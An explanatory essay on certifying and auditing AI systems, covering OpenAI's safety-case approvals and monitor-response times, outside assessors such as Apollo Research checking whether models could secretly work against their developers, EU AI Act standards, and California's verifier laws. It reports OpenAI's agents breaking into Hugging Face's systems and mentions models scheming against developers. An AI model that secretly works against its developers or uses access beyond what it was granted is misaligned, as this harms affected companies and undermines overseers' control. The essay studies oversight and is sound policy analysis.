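The damage from a failed case also depends on how quickly somebody responds. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take 360 actions in that hour. By November, IT之家 reported, OpenAI had a system that could halt a model's output within 35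 seconds of an order to stop. The agent could take only three or four more actions in that time, so nearly all of the delay would come from deciding to give the order.

卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes how OpenAI plans to approve these cases. Another member of staff writes a dissent that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. If anyone later discovers a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, staff must immediately begin a prepared plan for pausing every affected run. This trigger is much stricter than the one for Makena, because a doubt about the argument is enough, without a failed trial.

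Everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, so the company certifies itself. In November it signed agreements with four outside assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, welcomed the choice of assessors but complained that they would have less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. One assessor, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers by assessing four claims: that training didn't reward such behaviour, that demanding tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that people could detect the reasoning behind it. The first three concern training, tests and use that can be examined now, while the fourth concerns what would happen if a model tried. Apollo can assess all four without predicting how OpenAI's next model will behave.

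In an earlier post, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi praised the guidelines but doubted that following all of them would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. A list of safeguards addresses the dangers its writers thought of, but a safety case also requires an argument that they haven't missed anything important. That is difficult when the system may acquire abilities that no earlier system had.

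OpenAI's leaders have since suggested that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a fixed level of capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They would set these levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers can often forecast perplexity for a large training run from a series of smaller ones, which is an advantage for early decisions. But OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that it misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, and that companies' figures are hard to compare. A developer might therefore predict the perplexity of its next model quite accurately and still be surprised by what the model can do.

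### Changes approved in advance

Regulators have an easier job when a company already has a finished version and wants permission to change it later. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a medical device. Under the FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, the plan should describe the intended changes, include a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The company can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

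Suppose a program flags suspected strokes in brain scans. Its plan might let the company retrain it for a new make of scanner if the new version finds at least 92% of the strokes in a fresh set of scans and raises no more false alarms than the original. When the FDA approves the plan, it judges that any version that stays within the plan and passes the test will be safe and effective enough, even though it doesn't know what the next version will be like. The nuclear regulator does much the same when it judges a reactor's criteria before anyone builds the reactor.

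A badly written protocol can let a device get steadily worse. If the protocol allowed each version's detection rate to be one percentage point lower than the last, a device that found 95% of strokes could fall to 85% after ten updates and pass every time. It would then miss 150 of every 1,000 strokes instead of 50. The protocol can prevent this by requiring every new version to be compared with the one the FDA originally reviewed.

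Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has a similar rule. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that keep learning in use, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider had already determined it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the provider will keep the system compliant as it changes.

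The EU can decide in law which changes to an AI system count as "substantial", but a change can make the system more dangerous whatever its legal classification. For most uses that the EU AI Act lists as high-risk, the provider does the assessment itself, so it may be the only one to have examined its plan for future changes. If that plan is vague, an exemption for changes made under it would be valid but would give users little reason for confidence.

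### Labelling a system dangerous early

Companies and lawmakers also label AI systems dangerous before anyone has established that they are. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. In July 2025 the company treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

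OpenAI made a more disruptive decision of this kind on 7 August 2026, when it determined that an unreleased model, Astra, might have Critical capabilities in cybersecurity. It required monitoring whenever Astra used tools and applied its strictest security rules to work with the model. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Eleven days after the decision, many workloads involving Astra were still on hold until engineers could move them to more secure systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that the company had also postponed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning. The designation wasn't the only cause, since OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July.

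"Astra may be dangerous" describes the evidence OpenAI had in August, so it could be true then whatever capabilities Astra turned out to have. The label "Astra may be safe" could also have been true, but it wouldn't have justified giving anyone access, because a possible danger is a reason to take precautions and the chance that it is absent isn't much of a reason to drop them.

Article 52 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, uses a label that people can apply accurately in advance. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses a systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. If a developer plans a 100-day training run that will use 2 × 10²⁵ operations at a steady rate, the run will cross the threshold on day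 50. The developer knows this as soon as it commits to the plan, so the two weeks begin before training does. The developer can argue that its model is an exception.

The amount of computing is only a rough guide to danger, but the developer plans it and so can know it before the model exists. California's bill used the same measure to decide which models it covered. Its first version combined an early danger label, based on a number the developer controlled, with an early safety label, based on a forecast of what the model could do. The committee removed the safety label but kept the danger label.

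The two labels also have different costs when they are wrong. Let *d* be the chance that a model is dangerous, *H* the harm that precautions would prevent if it is, and *C* what the precautions cost in money and delay. Treating the model as dangerous is worth it if

*d* × *H* > *C*

If the precautions cost $20 million and would prevent $1 billion of harm, the developer should take them whenever *d*, the probability that the model is harmful, is above 2%. A safety label that removes these precautions is justified only if the developer is at least 98% confident that the model is harmless. Before training, a developer can easily have enough evidence for a label that requires the precautions, but hardly ever has enough for one that removes them.

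A developer that labels models dangerous as a precaution will apply the label to many harmless ones. That can be a sensible policy, but outsiders shouldn't read the label as a finding that the model is dangerous. If OpenAI treats a model as High because it has a 2% chance of being dangerous, the model is probably harmless.

A mistaken danger label is also easier to discover than a mistaken safety label. A developer whose system is labeled dangerous has to pay for precautions, so it has a reason to run tests that might show they are unnecessary. A mistaken safety label saves the developer money, and the first version of SB 1047 did not require it to test before claiming one. The people who would bear most of the harm from a biological weapon or a cyberattack had no part in the decision to label the system safe.

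Restrictions that follow from a danger label can delay useful work, including work on safety, and OpenAI had to give its safety and alignment research priority in moving to the new systems. A company that labels its own models may also put itself at a disadvantage to its competitors. InfoCom reports that OpenAI complained that pausing training had hurt it competitively, and that it didn't know whether other companies applied comparable standards. Such a company has a reason to apply the label late, or to decide that the evidence isn't quite strong enough.

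The case for precaution is weaker for less dangerous systems. For example, a customer that uses an AI agent to pay invoices might spend $5,000 a month on an employee who approves every payment. If the employee would prevent $20,000 a month in losses from an unsafe agent, the expense is justified only while the chance that the agent is unsafe exceeds 25%. A successful trial could bring that chance below 25%.

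### One agent at five dates

Instead of granting one early certificate or waiting until July, the certifier of the invoice agent can issue a series of statements, each limited to what is true on the day. OpenAI does something similar within the company. It says a model needs one safety review to move from research to internal use and another before release.

Suppose training runs from 1 March to 1 July, the trials finish on 31 July, the customer fully deploys the agent on 1 September, and the first update follows on 1 October. P is still a failure rate below one payment in 100,000.

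| Date | Claim | Evidence | Powers | Expires | Withdrawn if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March: plan | The company has a credible plan and has accepted a fixed test for P | The training plan and the written test | To train the agent in a sandbox, and to show the statement to customers and lenders | 31 July | The company departs from the plan or the test |
| 1 July: trained | Version 1.0 is finished, and nobody has yet shown that it has P | A digital fingerprint of the weights, and checks on the sandbox | To make simulated payments | 31 July | The weights change, or the agent gets out of the sandbox |
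| 31 July: tested | Version 1.0 made 300,000 test payments without a failure | The certifier's own trial, with records from the simulated bank | To make real payments up to $5,000 a day, if an employee approves each one | 31 October | The trial proves faulty, or the company had seen the test invoices |
| 1 September: deployed | This customer's copy is version 1.0, works under the tested conditions, and did so in August without a failure | An inspection of the copy, and the bank's records for August | To pay without approval | 30 November | The agent fails twice in a quarter, or the conditions change |
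| 1 October: updated | Version 1.1 differs only in ways that the change plan lists, and passed an equivalent test | A comparison of the versions, and a new trial | The same as version 1.0 | Still 30 November | The change turns out to be unlisted, or any trigger for version 1.0 occurs |

The March statement lets the company sign its customer and look for a loan, its main reasons for wanting an early certificate. The agent gets no access to money, so the statement puts nobody's account at risk if training fails. The July statement is a mild danger label, since under it a finished agent counts as unsafe until someone shows otherwise. This does the customer little harm because she doesn't yet depend on the agent.

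A successful trial can miss problems that appear in daily use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that the company's existing tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring before it restored limited access. Having an employee approve every payment for another month, in August, gives the invoice customer the same opportunity to find and address failures while the employee can still stop a bad payment.

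The trigger for withdrawal in September takes some calculation. If the customer makes 50,000 payments a quarter, even an agent that only just meets P will sometimes fail. These are the chances that an agent would lose its certificate in a quarter under different triggers, assuming that failures are independent:

| Withdraw after | Agent at the limit (1 failure in 100,000) | Agent ten times worse |
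|---|---|---|
| 1 failure | 39% | 99% |
| 2 failures | 9% | 96% |
| 3 failures | 1% | 88% |

Withdrawing certification after two failures is a reasonable compromise, because withdrawing it after one would penalize too many good agents and waiting for a third would leave too many bad ones certified. The certifier should still respond to the first failure, for example by suspending the agent's power to pay without approval during an investigation. This suspension is another precautionary danger label. If the failure was a fluke, the customer has lost a few days of an employee's time. The certifier should count failures from the bank's records, not the agent's own log.

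Updates are difficult to certify because the test is so large. At 50,000 payments a quarter, 300,000 test payments equal a year and a half of real work, and the certifier needs new invoices each time so that the company can't train the agent on the old ones. A company that updates its agent every week would probably have to combine the changes into one release a month. The change plan might allow new invoice formats and better reading of scanned documents. If the company gave the agent a new underlying model, or the power to add suppliers to the approved list, the new version would return to the second row of the table and start with simulated payments.

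The company can't always wait a month, or for 300,000 payments, before installing a security patch. The plan could let it install the patch immediately if an employee approves every payment until the patched version passes the test.

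## What legal protection the EU and California attach to AI certificates and audits

Suppose the invoice company keeps to that schedule and its agent still sends $50,000 to a stranger. Whether the certifier's statements help the company with a regulator or in court depends on the law, which differs between the European Union and California. In the EU, if a company builds a system to an official standard, the regulator has to prove that the system breaks the rules. In California, a developer that has paid for an audit can offer it as evidence if somebody sues.

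### How a European standard shifts the burden of proof

The invoice agent probably wouldn't have to meet the EU AI Act's strictest requirements, because paying a company's bills isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. But suppose the same company also sells a program that ranks job applicants, which is on the list.

The Act requires the program to have an appropriate level of accuracy, which gives an engineer no number to aim for. The EU fills such gaps with technical standards, as it has long done for lifts and toys:

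1. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, for a standard on accuracy.
2. A committee of experts from industry, universities and civil society writes it. Commission staff attend but don't draft.
3. The Commission compares the finished standard with the Act. If it approves, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.
4. The company builds the program to the standard and checks the result.
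5. The law then presumes that the program meets the requirements that the standard covers.

The last step is the presumption of conformity. The European Commission explains that it shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which have to disprove conformity.

A burden of proof matters only when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose authorities investigate 100 programs and find that 70 clearly comply and 10 clearly don't, but can't tell whether the other 20 do. The presumption keeps those 20 on the market, whereas companies would have to withdraw them if they had to prove compliance. Inconclusive cases are probably rare among lifts, because an engineer can load a cable until it breaks. Nobody can test a program on next year's job applicants, so the same presumption is likely to protect an AI company more often than a lift maker.

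The presumption doesn't depend on a certificate, since companies assess most high-risk systems themselves. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a company may assess a system that identifies people by their faces or other physical features only if it has fully applied the cited standards, or common specifications that the Commission can issue in their place. Otherwise an outside body must assess it.

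The presumption works like the safety rule in one respect, with conformity to the standard in place of the safety property P. A company that misread the standard never had the presumption, even if nobody has noticed the mistake. But the presumption is available only where a standard exists, and most of the Act's requirements have no standard.

### A standard for management and none for accuracy

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in ten areas. They missed a deadline in April 2025 and another that August. The first duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from August 2026, so companies would have had to meet requirements without an official way to show compliance. A recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, attributes a heavier burden than expected partly to the late standards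 and partly to member states' slowness in setting up assessment bodies.

The Omnibus moved the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The EU could instead have let companies claim a presumption of conformity by following draft standards. Postponing the duties avoided giving legal protection based on unfinished standards, but job applicants will wait another 16 months for the Act's safeguards.

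CEN and CENELEC adopted the first standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's citation of it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. At that point the standards on risk management, accuracy and robustness were still unfinished.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes EN 18286 as covering a company's quality management system, which the Act addresses in Article 17. The Act's requirements for the AI system itself are in Articles 9 to 15. The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* notes that a standard gives a presumption of conformity only with the requirements it covers.

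So if the company fully followed EN 18286, a regulator who doubted its quality management would have to prove that it fell short. But if the regulator asked whether the program ranks applicants accurately, the company would have to show that it does. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate wouldn't help with either question, because the Commission considers that standard's goals and definitions inconsistent with the Act's requirements.

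Customers could still take "complies with the first harmonised standard under the AI Act" as a claim about the program. But ANEC, a European consumer organisation whose experts helped with the standard, expects it to give consumers stronger safeguards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). That is plausible, since a company that records and investigates complaints will find some of its program's faults, though how many would depend on the company.

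The people who write these standards have considerable influence over what regulators can demand. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has questioned the Commission about how open and inclusive the standard-writing process is. The Commission's main safeguard is to review a standard before citing it.

Developers of general-purpose models do not yet have a presumption of conformity. The Commission has endorsed a voluntary code of practice that they can follow as a way to comply with the Act, but it describes the presumption as "unique to harmonised standards". A regulator therefore doesn't have to start by assuming that a developer complies, even if the developer signed the code.

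### One injury claim under three versions of a bill

The presumption of conformity concerns a company's obligations to the regulator. California's Senate Bill 813 originally dealt with claims for compensation by people injured by AI systems.

Suppose a certifier certifies a pharmacy's AI agent in March after reading the training plan, and the developer releases the agent in May. The agent tells a customer, Maria, to take a tablet twice a day when her doctor prescribed one a day. She falls ill in June, spends a week in hospital and sues the developer for $80,000. The agent's first proper test was due in July.

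The early version of the bill made certification an affirmative defence, which defeats a claim even if everything the plaintiff says is true. If the March certificate was valid under the certifier's rules, Maria would have lost even if she proved that the agent got one dose in ten wrong. The certificate would have protected the developer as well as one based on a year of trials.

*Certification as a presumption of reasonable care.* By May 2025 the defence had become a rebuttable presumption, the kind of protection that LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes. The court would have assumed the developer had taken reasonable care until Maria proved otherwise. An engineer's email warning about wrong doses might have been enough. She could also have pointed out that nobody had tested the agent before release.

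The presumption might have changed less than its name suggests, because someone who sues for negligence normally has to prove carelessness anyway. The presumption would probably have helped the developer most if Maria had little evidence, for instance by making it easier for a judge to end the case before trial. It might not have helped at all if she had claimed that the agent was a defective product, because some such claims succeed without proof of carelessness.

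Under the law the governor signed on 9 September 2026, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a lawsuit. The developer can tell the court about its audit, but Maria's lawyer can ask what the auditor examined, and few juries would be persuaded by an audit of a training plan.

According to the text that GovBuddy reproduces, the relevant fact is that somebody performed an audit in accordance with a standard identified under the law, but the clause doesn't mention passing it. Lawyers writing for Mondaq call the clause's meaning unclear but expect that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could also count against the developer. If the auditor had reported wrong doses and the developer had released the agent anyway, the audit would be Maria's best evidence.

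The three versions would also have affected what the developer did before anyone was hurt. Suppose 200 users have claims like Maria's, worth $16 million in total, and that $3 million of testing before release would have prevented half of the injuries. The shares of successful claims below are invented, and for simplicity they are the same whether or not the developer tests:

| Version | Claims that succeed | Developer pays without testing | Testing would save |
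|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative defence | None | Nothing | Nothing |
| Presumption of care | 25% | $4 million | $2 million |
| Audit as evidence | 60% | $9.6 million | $4.8 million |

A developer that cares only about money would pay for the tests only in the last of the three cases. If the certifier refused to certify an untested agent, the developer might run the tests in all three, because the certificate would be worth having. A complete defence therefore leaves only the certifier to make developers careful, and a certifier that grants certificates early doesn't do this.

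Supporters of strong protection can reply that developers won't submit to a demanding audit unless they get something for it. This is a serious problem for the law as signed, because audits under it are voluntary and cost money. A developer that expects a bad report has good reason not to commission one, since the report might be used as evidence against it. Developers that expect to do well may then commission most of the audits, which would produce reassuring reports but leave the more dangerous systems unexamined.

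The protection shrank as the bill moved towards becoming law, which fits a wider pattern. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills with rules elsewhere, found that the most demanding state bills had stalled, while modest bills that mirrored existing industry practice had passed. In this case the industry also lost something, because the first draft would have given developers the most protection.

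### Choosing the auditors before the standards

The law California eventually adopted deals mostly with independent verification organisations, or verifiers, which propose their own methods when they apply to a state agency for designation. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for example because of misleading reports, conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity. A verifier may charge the developer it assesses a market rate, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. That rule doesn't stop a developer from switching to another verifier the next year, which was part of the problem in Gujarat.

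The state's designation applies only to the verifier. The law disclaims endorsement of any AI system or model and requires the agency to publish a similar disclaimer on its website. But a customer who sees that a "state-designated" verifier has assessed an agent may never visit that website.

No section of the final law tells the agency to decide how safe an AI system has to be. An earlier version went further in that direction, with a state commission and a category of "advanced" safety standards above the minimum ones, according to a California Assembly analysis. The final law has neither. It asks the agency to consider existing standards when it writes its criteria for auditors, and to convene working groups that help identify standards. Until the agency identifies a standard, no audit can be in accordance with one, so the clause that might help a developer in court cannot apply.

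A companion law, AB 1405, covers a wider group of auditors. Mondaq reports that from 1 January 2029, anyone in California who offers or carries out an audit of the controls a developer needs to comply with state law must register first. To register, an auditor submits information about its services, accreditations and procedures. It may not review its own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the client within the previous 12 months. If these rules applied to AIUC, whose staff help companies close gaps and then run the tests, it might have to separate the two jobs. They probably wouldn't apply to the invoice company's certificate, because the company needs it to satisfy a customer rather than to comply with state law.

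AB 1405's rules for audit reports may turn out to be its most useful part. The auditor must report the audit's scope, results and limitations, and keep the supporting documents for at least ten years. If a developer relied on an audit of a training plan, an honest auditor would have to state as a limitation that nobody had tested the finished agent. Maria's lawyer could get that from the report, even if the case came to court years later.

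Nine days after signing both laws, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California to move faster. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) brought the deadline for the verifier criteria forward from 1 January 2028 to 1 May 2027, and required the agency to have the register of auditors running by 1 December 2027. It also gave officials until 16 November 2026 to consult national experts and recommend changes to the law. They had to consider placing verifiers inside AI companies and an emergency shutdown for the most advanced models. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) points out that the shutdown idea resembles a requirement in the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

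Another question in the order was whether outsiders should verify the safety frameworks and risk assessments that developers of frontier models have to file, under standards that a verifier had judged adequate. Under the recommendations that Newsom published on 18 November, the state would instead set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The advisers also proposed that the state license verifiers and consider assigning them to developers, CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports. The legislature would have to pass these proposals. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on two others, fuller incident reporting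 and the shutdown power.

### Whether California got the order wrong

Supporters of the September laws argued that industry can't be left to "grade its own homework", as Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, put it in a quote in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* presents the flexibility of SB 813 as a virtue. This view has some merit, because nobody yet knows the best way to test an advanced model, and auditors who try different methods and report on them every year may find out sooner than a committee would. The EU put the standards first, but more than three years after requesting them, it had cited only one, on management.

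Critics can answer that independent verification without set standards isn't much better than self-assessment. When SB 813 passed the legislature, ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* pointed out that experts would still have to develop the standards, qualifications and procedures. Suppose the invoice agent sends one payment in 20,000 to the wrong account, five times the rate that P allows. One verifier proposes a test of 1,000 payments and another a test of 300,000, and both require a perfect score. If failures are independent, the agent has a 95% chance of passing the first test and about one chance in three million of passing the second. Both verifiers could be competent, honest and designated by the state, but the company would naturally hire the one with the shorter test.

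A standard also wouldn't remove worries about auditors' independence. A METR employee told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI companies, CalMatters reports. The pressure can come from practical needs as well as fees. According to Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, METR used about $400,000 worth of AI processing to investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI paid for the credits. If a verifier can't afford its own investigation, the company under investigation has some say in how thorough it is.

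Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on California's earlier law about frontier models, says that rules introduced too soon may entrench methods that don't work, while rules introduced too late leave people exposed in the meantime. The harm from a premature method depends on how much legal protection the audit gives. A court can discount a weak test after hearing how the verifier ran it if the audit is only evidence, but has to accept the test if the audit gives a complete defence. California's decision to start with auditors is therefore easier to justify because the state dropped the legal defence it had first proposed.

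Under the state standard in the November proposals, the two verifiers could no longer offer the invoice company such different tests, and audits would deserve more weight in court. But the standard might be wrong. If the state chose a test of 1,000 payments because most companies could manage that many, every verifier in California would pass the faulty agent 95% of the time.
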